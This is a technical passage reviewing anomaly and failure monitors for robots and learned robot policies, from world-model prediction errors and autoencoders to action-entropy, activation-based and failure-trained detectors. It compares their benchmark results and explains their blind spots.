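The score is high only if none of the predictions came close to what happened. This protects against false alarms when the outcome is naturally uncertain. But if the predictions are spread widely enough, one may land near a faulty outcome by chance.

Ensemble disagreement uses several networks in another way. With $\bar s_{t+1}$ for the average of their predictions, the score is

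$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \hat s_{t+1}^{(m)} - \bar s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Networks trained on the same normal data tend to disagree more in their predictions where the data were sparse. A score based on this disagreement therefore measures how familiar the state and action are. It does not use the observed next state, so a fault that changes only the outcome does not change the score.

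### A weak motor

Suppose a joint is at 0.50 radians and the policy commands a movement of 0.04 radians. A healthy motor would bring the joint to 0.54, but a worn motor that delivers half the movement would bring it only to 0.52.

The arm often passes through 0.52, so a density estimate for joint angles gives a low alarm score. Adding the command to the input doesn't raise the score, because commands of 0.04 are also common at that angle. Ensemble disagreement is low too, since all the networks were trained on plenty of data for this state and action and predict 0.54. The prediction error is the difference between 0.54 and the actual angle of 0.52. If the model is usually accurate to within 0.002, this error of 0.02 is ten times the normal error.

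The choice of input therefore matters as much as the choice of formula. A Mahalanobis distance computed on the angle, the command and the next angle together could catch the fault, because the fault changes the usual relationship between them.

Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, tested alarm scores on a real robotic crane with human operators. Of the 240 runs, 80 were normal. In 120 others, one of the crane's three motors ran at 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed, and in the other 40 something struck the load or its cable. They report average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. Random scores had an average precision of 0.17. With accurate motion tracking, two scores that treated each moment's states and actions separately reached 0.29 and 0.40, the higher from a Mahalanobis distance. A physics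 simulator tuned to the crane reached 0.77, and learned world models reached 0.84 to 0.93.

Much of this advantage depended on good measurements. When Beddow and colleagues replaced the motion tracking and motor sensors with ordinary cameras, a world model's score dropped from 0.84 to 0.41. Its prediction error, like any residual, includes measurement noise. The score of their own system, AWARE, dropped less, from 0.93 to 0.77. AWARE has a second alarm score based on an estimate of the crane's physical properties, and making that estimate from a few seconds of movement averages out some of the noise.

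### Which faults the scores detect

A motor fault can also become visible in the states alone if it lasts long enough to put the machine in an unusual state. Mittag and colleagues compared eight scores on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently. Eight numbers describe the spacecraft's position, velocity, tilt, spin and leg contact, and at each step the policy fires one of three engines or none. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning, and it lands reliably under normal conditions.

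They fitted every score to 30 normal flights and tested it on 20 flights for each fault. Each test flight lasted at most 500 steps, and the fault started at step 166. Besides the five scores above, they included a cumulative-sum test, a measure of how fast similar trajectories separate, and a score for "time-series features" (statistics such as averages, variances and slopes in a sliding window). Scores can drift during a flight even without a fault, so they compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal flight. For each fault, the table gives the score with the highest AUROC and the share of normal steps above the threshold that catches 95% of the faulty steps.

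| Fault | Best score | AUROC | Normal steps above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to the readings | time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings randomly set to zero | time-series features | 0.998 | 0% |
| Some readings shuffled in time | time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Regime switch: all readings shift and vary more | density estimate | 0.997 | 1% |
| Every movement enlarged by a fixed factor | prediction error | 0.927 | 17% |
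| Engine command sticks | density estimate | 0.919 | 51% |
| Movements enlarged gradually | prediction error | 0.869 | 49% |
| Readings arrive several steps late | prediction error | 0.697 | 85% |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | prediction error | 0.636 | 88% |

Detecting corrupted readings and regime switches is nearly solved here. But Mittag and colleagues altered the recordings after the flight, so the policy never reacted to a bad reading. The altered recordings also contain jumps that no real flight could produce, so real sensor faults may be less obvious.

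The argument about the weak motor does not apply to the stuck engine. The density estimate came first there because the lander soon drifted into positions and speeds it never reaches in normal flight. Mittag and colleagues warn against reading this as a diagnosis of the engine. The score responds to the consequences of the fault and would respond the same way to anything else that pushed the lander off course.

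Late readings are hard to detect because each one is a genuine reading from a normal flight, and most of the transitions between them are normal too. If readings arrive five steps late, the recording pairs each movement with the action taken five steps after the one that caused it. A dynamics model can detect the mismatch only when those two actions differ, and they don't differ during a long burn of the same engine.

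The AUROC of 0.636 in the last row probably understates how well the detector works. The benchmark labels every step after the onset as faulty, but the fault acts only while the main engine fires. Suppose the engine fires in 30% of those steps and the others look normal. A perfect detector would then rank the 30% correctly and do no better than chance on the rest, for an AUROC of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. So 0.636 may reflect the labels as much as the detector. An operator would care more about whether the alarm score rises at some point in the flight, which this AUROC doesn't measure.

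Picking the best score for each fault also requires knowing the fault in advance. Averaged over all nine faults, the prediction error had the highest AUROC at 0.874, followed by the time-series features at 0.839, the density estimate at 0.730, ensemble disagreement at 0.720, the autoencoder at 0.705 and the Mahalanobis distance at 0.649. The time-series features did best on three faults but were near chance level on the two hardest (0.533 and 0.489). The prediction error ranked first but was a poor alarm at the benchmark's threshold, which was the highest score in a set of normal transitions. It took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm, and it never raised one for the fault tied to the main engine.

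All these numbers come from one simulated task and one policy, but an older study suggests that the general pattern holds more widely. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, used prediction errors on seven simulated control tasks, including LunarLander and several walking robots. They fed the corrupted readings to the policy, so it did react to them. Averaged over four types of prediction model, AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the task, and 0.77 to 0.83 for changes in the dynamics, such as wind, different gravity or weaker motors. The changes in dynamics also tended to reduce the policy's reward more, so the more harmful faults were harder to detect. In both cases the alarms were far from usable, because they went off falsely at about one normal time step in ten.

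### When the model reproduces the fault

Reconstruction error can be zero even when readings are far outside the normal range. Suppose a cart has a speed sensor on each of its two wheels and always drives straight, at up to 1 metre a second, so the two readings are normally equal. A small autoencoder compresses them to their average and rebuilds both from it. If the sensors read 0.5 and 0.7, it rebuilds both as 0.6, and the error is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. If both sensors read 50, which is 50 times the cart's top speed, it rebuilds both as 50 and the error is zero.

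Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove this for linear autoencoders in general. A fully trained one keeps a few directions in the data, the columns of a matrix $V$, and rebuilds an input $x$ as $xVV^\top$. Now take any input made up only of those directions, $a = cV^\top$. Because the directions are perpendicular and of length one, $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix, and

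$$aVV^\top = cV^\top V V^\top = cV^\top = a$$

The error is zero however large $c$ is, so it stays zero however far $a$ lies from the training data. Networks with the common ReLU activation are not linear overall, but they can behave linearly beyond the edge of their training data, where no more units switch on or off. Their error can then also stay at or near zero far from the data.

Bouman and Heskes also tried an image autoencoder trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. In its compressed space, they found an image that resembles none of these digits but has a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. They searched for this image deliberately, and such images did not turn up with every choice of digits and random seed. A real fault need not produce abnormal data that the autoencoder reconstructs this well, but some faults plausibly do, such as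 a failing power supply that scales several sensor readings by the same factor. Measuring errors on normal data alone can't show how often this happens.

Large pretrained models make the problem worse, because their developers want them to rebuild any video well. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, monitored a robot camera that reads gauges in an office and at an industrial site. They used NVIDIA's Cosmos video tokenizer, which compresses and rebuilds video, without further training. They then trained two small models to predict the next compressed frame, one from videos of good readings and one from videos of known failures, such as a blocked view of the gauge. A video that fitted neither model, for example because of glare or blur, counted as an anomaly.

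| Score (threshold at the 90% quantile) | Anomalies correct | Known failures correct | Successes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error in pixels | 49% | 49% | 40% |
| Prediction error in the compressed space | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Mahalanobis distance in the compressed space | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Ho and colleagues attribute the first row's results to the tokenizer's training, which left "little anomaly signal even for a failure video". Shrinking the images further before they entered the tokenizer hardly helped, raising the two right-hand figures by two or three points and lowering the first by four. They distrust the Mahalanobis distance despite its high numbers, because it overfitted the calibration videos and could reject good readings that merely look different.

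The prediction error used the same tokenizer and did well, so a monitor can work with a pretrained encoder. Its success seems to depend on the score coming from a part trained only on the robot's own task. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reports a similar result for a real two-armed robot, where the uncertainty of a world model trained only on normal runs distinguished normal runs from failures.

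An alarm can also miss a fault because the model has adapted to it. AWARE estimates the crane's motor strength as it runs. If its world model used the latest estimate, it would soon predict the slow movement of a weak motor correctly, and the prediction error would shrink while the fault remained. Beddow and colleagues therefore give the model the estimate from normal operation and separately compare the new estimate with the old one. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes Check-VLA, a monitor for robot policies that similarly checks planned actions against a separately trained world model whose parameters stay fixed.

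### When the model barely responds to the controls

Some monitors have to judge an action before the robot carries it out, when there is no outcome to compare with a prediction. They predict the next state and check whether it looks like the training data. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this check can pass a dangerous action.

The main example is a simulated vehicle that drives at constant speed and steers around an obstacle. The training data contain no collisions, so near the obstacle they include many positions but little variety in steering, because only some steering commands are safe there. A model trained on these data can learn that steering makes little difference near the obstacle. It then predicts nearly the same next state for a command that would cause a crash as for a safe one, and the monitor detects nothing unusual.

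Proposition 1 in the paper gives conditions under which this must happen. Fix the current state and take a command $u^*$ from the training data. Let $u$ be another command at distance $d$ from it. Write $H(u)$ for the true next state in the model's compressed space and $F(u)$ for the predicted one. The proposition assumes that, for all commands within some distance $r$ of $u^*$:

- the true next state moves by at least $m\,d$;
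- the predicted next state moves by at most $L\,d$, with $L$ smaller than $m$;
- the alarm score changes by at most $K$ for each unit that the predicted state moves.

Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the score at $u^*$ and the threshold, and let $\varepsilon_0$ be the prediction error at $u^*$. The score for $u$ can exceed the score for $u^*$ by at most $KLd$, so the monitor accepts $u$ whenever $KLd \le \gamma$. Meanwhile the true and predicted states move apart. The prediction error is at least $(m-L)d - \varepsilon_0$, which exceeds a chosen size $E$ once $d$ is large enough. Putting the two together, the monitor accepts every command with

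$$\frac{E+\varepsilon_0}{m-L} \;<\; d \;\le\; \min\left\{r,\; \frac{\gamma}{KL}\right\}$$

even though the prediction error is larger than $E$.

Suppose $m = 1$, $L = 0.1$, $K = 1$, $\gamma = 0.3$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$ and $r = 1$, and an error above $E = 0.4$ counts as serious. The left side is $0.45/0.9 = 0.5$ and the right side is 1, so the monitor accepts every command between 0.5 and 1 away from $u^*$, even though the error is serious for all of them. At a distance of 0.8, for example, the score uses at most 0.08 of its 0.3 margin, while the error is at least 0.67. If the model responded more strongly, with $L = 0.5$, the left side would be 0.9 and the right side 0.6, so no command would meet the condition. The monitor would then no longer be guaranteed to miss serious errors, but it might still miss them.

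The model can be very accurate on the training data and still fail in this way. A smaller $\varepsilon_0$ widens the range of commands for which the proposition guarantees a miss. A threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate doesn't help either, because that guarantee applies only to normal cases.

The proposition covers scores that depend on the command only through the predicted state, such as the nearest-neighbour distance, which is the average distance from the prediction to the most similar predictions in the training data. When Yu and colleagues changed the steering near the obstacle, this score stayed below the threshold on average, however large the change. Ensemble disagreement rose on average as the steering moved further from the training data, but it fell in some cases because networks with the same bias can give the same wrong answer. A flow-matching score responded best. It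 uses a network that maps normal transitions to random noise, and it measures how untypical the result is. This score takes the command as a direct input, but it also failed to flag some dangerous commands.

Their remedy is an extra penalty during training. It applies when the predicted next state responds too little to the command $u$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; g - \left\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial u} \right\rVert_F^2\right)\right]$$

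The norm adds up the squared responses of every predicted number to every part of the command, and the penalty applies only when the norm is below the target $g$. The penalty is also limited to training examples with many close neighbours (the best-supported 30% for the vehicle), because forcing a response where data are sparse could make the predictions worse. Training took about a fifth longer with the penalty.

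Yu and colleagues then used the scores to replace suspicious commands with safer ones. They tried this on the simulated vehicle, a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, and a real four-legged robot that has to avoid obstacles.

| Test | Ordinary model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, safe runs out of 200: nearest neighbour | 60% | 80% |
| Vehicle: flow matching | 91% | 96% |
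| Vehicle: ensemble disagreement | 38% | 44% |
| Arm with a fixed policy, failures in 1,000 runs | 19.6% | 15.0% |
| Arm with a policy trained inside the model, failures in 1,000 runs | 11.8% | 4.7% |
| Real robot, safe runs out of 50: nearest neighbour | 24% | 38% |
| Real robot: flow matching | 90% | 100% |
| Real robot: ensemble disagreement | 15% | 75% |

Every comparison favours the penalty, though some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The choice of score often mattered more than the penalty, since flow matching with the ordinary model did better than either of the other scores with the improved model. Part of the arm's gain came from doing less, as unfinished runs rose from 1.3% to 5.3% with the policy trained inside the model. The penalty makes the model respond to the controls but doesn't ensure that the response is correct, and a higher target isn't always better.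 Raising $g$ from 8 to 12 in the same test brought failures to 12.8%, slightly more than without any penalty.

### When the average hides the fault

Even a good dynamics model can give a weak alarm if its errors go into one overall number. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, built a monitor from DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a policy together with a world model. Engineers usually discard the world model after training. Here it keeps running and predicts the next 16 observations $\hat x$ at every step, and the score is the average error once the real observations $x$ have arrived:

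$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \lvert \hat x_{t+i} - x_{t+i} \rvert$$

Predicting further ahead gives small errors time to grow, but the complete score comes 16 steps late. Danesh and Fern found that longer predictions made it easier to detect a slowly drifting sensor but harder to detect one that suddenly reads zero.

The monitor reacted clearly to some large disturbances. When Domberg and Schildbach hit a flying quadcopter with a broomstick, the error peaked and returned to its earlier level. In another test, they waited until a simulated arm had picked up a ball and was holding it at a target, then tripled the gear ratio of the elbow so that the joint turned further for the same command. The smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. But it had reached about 1.5 earlier in the same run, while the healthy arm was finding and lifting the ball. A fixed threshold low enough to catch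 the elbow fault would therefore have raised a false alarm at the start.

The elbow's speed showed the fault much more clearly, while readings from other parts of the arm hardly changed. Domberg and Schildbach also made some changes that they couldn't distinguish from noise in the average error but that often showed up in individual readings. For example, if a robot has 40 readings and the error in one of them jumps from 0.1 to 2.1, the average rises by only 0.05. Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring single readings or small groups, but every extra threshold adds another chance of a false alarm.

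## Alarm scores from a policy's actions and internal activations

The monitors in the previous section learn how a machine normally behaves, and most of them would work with any controller. A learned policy chooses an action by compressing the camera images and passing the result through many layers, and a monitor can record what happens at each stage as further evidence. These records are often available before the arm moves, whereas a prediction error can be computed only afterwards.

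Many robot policies choose their actions partly at random. Two popular designs, diffusion and flow matching, start from random numbers and refine them in several steps into a short plan. Different random numbers give different plans for the same camera image, so a monitor can draw dozens of plans from the policy at one moment, although the arm carries out only one.

### Comparing successive plans

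STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), a score that Agia, Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how much a policy's successive plans differ where they overlap. For example, if the policy plans 16 steps ahead and replans after the arm carries out eight, the second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same eight steps. A large difference between them may mean that the policy is losing control of the task.

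Two single plans can differ by chance, so STAC compares whole batches. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, drew 256 plans each time the policy planned. They measured the difference between the old and new batches with the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$D^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are random plans from the old batch, and $b$ and $b'$ are random plans from the new one. The function $k$ is close to 1 for two similar plans and close to 0 for two very different ones.

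If a coffee machine stands between the table and the shelf, the arm can pass it on the left or the right. At first, half the plans go left and half go right. The arm then moves slightly to the left, after which all new plans go left. Two random plans from the old batch match half the time, two from the new batch always match, and an old plan matches a new one half the time. This gives $D^2 = 0.5 + 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, compared with zero for two identical batches. The score rises because the arm chose a side, which it had to do to get past the machine.

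Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that this weakens STAC in practice. On three simulated tasks with several good ways to proceed, STAC caught only 9%, 35% and 49% of the failures.

STAC's alarms also tend to come late. In one of the simulated tasks that Xu and colleagues used, an arm puts a square nut on a peg. Successful episodes lasted 151 steps on average, but the average STAC alarm came at step 352. STAC adds up the differences over the episode and raises an alarm when the total passes a fixed limit, which is set from the totals of successful episodes. Almost any episode will pass that limit if it goes on long enough, so the score partly measures elapsed time, like the clock in the first section. Römer and colleagues also found that adding up scores over the whole episode worked best on tasks where failures last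 much longer than successes. A limit that changed during the episode brought the average alarm on the nut task forward to step 119.

### Why variance misleads

A simpler idea is to draw many plans at one moment and measure how spread out they are. The obvious measure is variance, but it goes wrong at the coffee machine. Take one future step and record how far to the side each plan puts the gripper, from 10 cm left to 10 cm right:

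| Sampled plans | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All pass 10 cm to the left | 0 cm² | 0 bits |
| Half pass 10 cm to the left, half 10 cm to the right | 100 cm² | 1 bit |
| Spread evenly from 10 cm left to 10 cm right | 33 cm² | 3.3 bits |

Many of the plans in the last row run into the machine, yet their variance is only a third of that in the middle row, where every plan is good.

Entropy puts the rows in the right order. To compute it, divide the width into cells, here ten cells of 2 cm each, and count the share $p_c$ of plans that fall into each cell $c$:

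$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Two equally full cells give an entropy of 1 bit however far apart they are, and ten equally full cells give $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Römer and colleagues compute this entropy for the gripper's position at each step of a short plan, or chunk, and call the sum the action-chunk entropy.

The entropy is computed separately for each step because a histogram of whole plans would need far too many samples. This loses some information. If every plan jumped from left to right and back between steps, each step would still show two full cells and 1 bit of entropy. Entropy also can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong. If all the plans hit the coffee machine in the same place, the entropy is zero.

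### Unfamiliar observations inside the policy

A policy turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it plans. Scores that flag unusual inputs often work better on embeddings than on raw images, because the policy's training tends to remove details from the embeddings that don't matter for the task.

Random network distillation uses two networks. Engineers give the target network $g$ random weights and never train it. They train the predictor network $f$ to reproduce the target's outputs on embeddings $o$ from successful episodes. The score is the remaining difference:

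$$z = \lVert f(o) - g(o) \rVert$$

The predictor has learned to copy the target's arbitrary outputs only for familiar embeddings, so the difference between their outputs usually grows when the arm encounters something new.

Xu and colleagues use a learned density in their system, FAIL-Detect. Like the flow-matching score in the previous section, it comes from a network that carries normal data to random noise $Z$, which has a standard normal distribution. Here the data are embeddings from successful episodes. For a new embedding $o$, the network estimates the matching noise in a single step, and the score is the squared length of that estimate:

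$$\hat Z = o + f(o, 0), \qquad z = \lVert \hat Z \rVert^2$$

A large value means that the estimate would be unlikely as a sample of the noise, and so that the embedding is probably unusual. (The single step makes this closer to random network distillation than it looks. If the training pairs each embedding with independently drawn noise, the best prediction for $\hat Z$ on familiar data is the average noise, which is zero. The score then mostly measures how badly the network does a job that it learned only on familiar data.)

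The comparison covered nine scores on four simulated tasks, each with the usual camera position and with the camera moved up 10 cm during the episode. With a flow-matching policy, it used 12,000 test episodes. The scores were ranked on two accuracy measures in each of the eight settings, giving 16 rankings. The learned density was in the top three in 11 of them, random network distillation in 10 and STAC in nine. On the nut task, the learned density took 0.04 seconds a step to compute, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC.

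In simulation, the best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy. On a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill, it averaged about 74%, with 20 or 50 test episodes per setting. Both figures somewhat overstate the accuracy to expect in practice, because an engineer has to choose one score before knowing which will do best. Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

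### Requiring two warnings at once

An unfamiliar tablecloth can raise a score based on observations, and a free choice between several routes can raise the action entropy, even when the arm is about to succeed. Römer and colleagues therefore combine both kinds of score in a monitor called FIPER, which uses action-chunk entropy and random network distillation on the policy's embeddings. FIPER sums each score over a recent window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same step. With the orange tablecloth, for example, the distillation sum may be high, but FIPER raises no alarm if the sampled plans still agree.

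They tested it on 1,500 episodes of three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and 40 episodes of two real tasks (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table). In most episodes they changed something to provoke failures, such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair. The monitor learned from 50 successful episodes per simulated task and 10 per real one. The table gives averages over the five tasks. Alarm times are for failed episodes and are given as a share of the maximum episode length.

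| Alarm when | Failures caught | False alarm rate per successful episode | Balanced accuracy | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high (FIPER) | 92% | 35% | 78% | 0.30 |
| Entropy alone is high | 92% | 44% | 74% | 0.25 |
| Observation score alone is high | 89% | 55% | 67% | 0.18 |
| Either score is high | 100% | 95% | 53% | 0.02 |

For comparison, the learned density from FAIL-Detect had a balanced accuracy of 69% and STAC 68%.

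Removing either score from FIPER barely changes the share of failures caught but adds false alarms. The effect of each removal is uncertain because each version's result uses the window that worked best for it, and the observation score alone also uses a different type of threshold. The benefit of adding the observation score to entropy comes almost entirely from the real-robot tasks. In the three simulated tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy was at most one percentage point higher than that of entropy alone. On the real-robot chair task, it was 96%, compared with 80% for entropy alone, but that difference amounts to about four fewer false alarms in some 13 successful episodes.

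Even FIPER's false alarm rate would be too high for most uses. If the rates in the table held for an arm that fails in 1% of episodes, about 97% of alarms would be false. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy may be too low for an assembly line, where false alarms are costly.

The last row of the table also shows why average detection time isn't enough to judge a monitor. An alarm on either score comes almost immediately, but also in nearly every successful episode. Römer and colleagues point out that a monitor that raised an alarm at the first step of every episode would have a perfect detection time. One method they tested, which measures the distance to clusters of familiar embeddings, did this on the chair task, catching every failure at time 0.00 with a false alarm rate of 100%.

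They propose a measure that rewards early alarms without rewarding a monitor that always raises one. Each caught failure counts as $1 - t_i/T$, where $t_i$ is the time of the alarm in failed episode $i$ and $T$ is the maximum episode length, and each missed failure counts as 0. The measure averages two numbers, the mean of these values over failed episodes and the share of successful episodes without an alarm. A monitor that always raises an alarm gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = 0.5$. FIPER gets 0.65, entropy alone 0.63 and the learned density 0.60, so the differences are smaller than those in accuracy.

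### Disagreement between copies of a policy

Entropy rises when the policy hasn't learned what to do, but also when it has learned many good ways to do it. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, separate these cases by comparing a small group of flow-matching models trained on the same data. If half of each model's plans pass left of the coffee machine and half pass right, the models agree even though the plans vary. If all of one model's plans pass left and all of another's pass right, at least one of the models has probably learned too little about the situation.

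Comparing finished plans would require many samples, so they compare how the models build them. A flow-matching model moves random numbers towards a plan, and at each stage $s$, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished plan, it computes a velocity $u_s$ that gives the direction and speed of the next move. The paper proves, under some regularity conditions, that the differences between two models' velocities determine how far apart their distributions of plans are:

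$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1 \,\|\, p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert u^1_s - u^2_s \rVert^2\right] ds$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The expectation is over the first model's partly built plans. The factor $s/(1-s)$ gives more weight to differences that occur when the plan is nearly finished. The alarm score, velocity-field disagreement, averages an estimate of this divergence over all pairs of models.

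In simulation and on real robots, the score detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. When the researchers used it to choose the tasks and starting positions for new demonstrations, the policies' average success rate on three real tasks was 47%, instead of 39% with the same number of demonstrations. This is good evidence that the score identifies real gaps in what a policy has learned. But it shares a weakness with the ensembles in the previous section, because models with the same bias can produce the same wrong plan.

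### Learning from failed episodes

None of the scores described so far needs examples of failure. This is an advantage, because failures can damage the robot and take too many forms to collect them all. But these scores measure unfamiliarity, inconsistency or indecision, and a robot arm can fail without any of these. Engineers who have recordings of failures can train a monitor to predict failure directly.

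Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, do this for vision-language-action models. These models often receive instructions that they never saw in training, so engineers can't collect failures for every task. SAFE takes the activations of the model's last layer, just before the model turns them into actions, and feeds them to a small network with one or two layers. Someone has to label each training episode as a success or a failure, but nobody has to mark when things went wrong. One version of the small network, $g$, scores each moment's activations $e_\tau$ separately and adds up the results:

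$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each value to the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the total in failed episodes and lowers it in successful ones. The network adds less than a millisecond to each step. Drawing ten plans instead of one, as a sampling score would require, made two of the policies 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

A running total can again have the clock problem, because successful episodes end early in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Gu and colleagues therefore compared all episodes of a LIBERO task at the step where the shortest one ended. On their real robot, every episode of a task ran for the same number of steps. The policies were OpenVLA and two models from Physical Intelligence, π₀ and π₀-FAST. The table gives AUROC for the running-total version, using several random splits of the tasks into those used for training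 (seen) and those held back (unseen).

| Policy and setting | Episodes | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 500 | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 500 | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| π₀, LIBERO | 500 | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| Reproduction of π₀, SimplerEnv simulator | 800 | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| π₀-FAST, real robot arm | 780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |

In simulation, the average fell only from 0.814 on seen tasks to 0.780 on unseen ones, but on the real arm the monitor lost about three-fifths of its advantage over chance. The best alternative there, the distance to the nearest recorded activations, fell similarly, from 0.804 to 0.603.

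Gu and colleagues suggest that the real failures were too varied. In LIBERO, failing π₀-FAST episodes look alike because the arm often swings into odd positions and out of the camera's view. The activations from these episodes cluster together. The 13 real tasks ranged from closing a door to unfolding a cloth, and a two-dimensional plot of their activations showed no clear separation between successes and failures.

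The alarms often came before a person watching the video would have stepped in. With π₀-FAST in LIBERO, SAFE caught 40% of the failures after a single time step. The arm has hardly moved by then, so the monitor can't have detected a slip or a bad grip. It may have picked up an awkward starting position, or just a task this policy often fails.

### What a successful readout means

If a small network can predict failure from a policy's activations, the activations contain information about failure. That information may not cause the failure, and the policy may not even use it. For example, the camera may show a mug slipping. The policy encodes the whole image, so the slip may affect the activations even if the later computation ignores it. The small network can then detect a slip that the policy doesn't respond to.

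The information may also be about something that merely accompanies failure. If the policy usually fails to stack blocks but rarely fails to close a drawer, a network that recognises the task can predict failure fairly well without detecting anything going wrong, and it would be of little use on a new task. Recognising the task can't explain SAFE's result on seen tasks with the real arm, because Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. But the network could still have learned signs that only work for one task, such as how a marker usually lies next to a cup before the gripper misses it. The large drop on unseen tasks fits this explanation.

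To test whether the activations contribute to the arm's failures, engineers would have to change them and observe the arm. If it failed less often when they shifted the activations towards the pattern of successful episodes, the activations would probably play a part in the failures. A monitor can be useful without this evidence, but somebody who wants to repair the policy needs it.

### Finding the moment of failure

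SAFE labels each training episode as a whole, so its network learns from some ordinary movements mislabeled as failures. If an arm drops a mug at step 180 of 300, the label "failure" also applies to the first 179 steps, in which the arm may have done nothing wrong.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use the same kind of labels differently. For each pair of a failed and a successful episode, they compare only the highest scores:

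$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}} = \max\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{failed}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{successful}}\right)$$

This penalty falls to zero when the failed episode's peak is higher than the successful episode's by the margin $m$. The network can reduce the penalty by giving high scores to events that occur only in failures. Raising the score for an ordinary reaching movement doesn't help, because successful episodes contain the same movement and their peaks would rise too.

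A second penalty keeps the score high afterwards. It treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure and applies unless the average from that step on exceeds the average before it by another margin. Suppose the scores in a failed episode are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7. The sharpest rise is at the fourth step, and the average is 0.13 before it and 0.75 from that step on, so with a margin of 0.5 there is no penalty. Used alone, this penalty reached a balanced accuracy of only 58% with OpenVLA and 60% with π₀, since an untrained score may rise most sharply at any step. The first penalty alone reached 83% and 86%, and the two together reached 84% and 89%.

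Park and colleagues also retested the earlier methods on LIBERO. The table gives balanced accuracy:

| Score | Trained on failures | OpenVLA: seen / unseen tasks | π₀: seen / unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | no | 67% / 62% | 62% / 49% |
| Action-chunk entropy | no | 61% / 60% | 67% / 61% |
| Learned density, adapted to use failures | yes | 66% / 55% | 79% / 68% |
| SAFE, running total | yes | 82% / 78% | 87% / 80% |
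| Hide-and-Seek | yes | 85% / 83% | 89% / 89% |

Examples of failure seem to help a great deal with these large models, if the monitor learns from them well. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the two sampling scores. Park and colleagues drew only ten plans at a time, while the tests of FIPER used between 30 and 256. They also had to adapt STAC to OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time and so has no overlapping plans.

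On a real robot arm with a newer policy, π₀.₅, Hide-and-Seek scored 91% and 97% on unseen tasks from two groups, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE. On seen tasks, SAFE scored slightly higher in the first group (99% against 97%) but much lower in the second (78% against 97%).

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) collect more detailed labels for some episodes. They first train a network to predict a rough score that needs no human labels and rises when successive plans disagree and when the planned movements are large. They then select the 15% of episodes from the seen tasks about which the network is least certain, and people mark when the arm went off course and whether it recovered.

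They recorded 500 LIBERO episodes per policy, kept 410 of them for testing, and scored every time step as well as every episode. For single steps on unseen tasks, AUROC with π₀ was 0.905, compared with 0.766 for SAFE. With OpenVLA the best version reached only 0.665, slightly below SAFE's 0.677, and for whole episodes it was close to chance at 0.561. (Scoring single steps doesn't remove the clock problem, because the failing steps come late in an episode. A score that simply rose with time would also do better than chance.)

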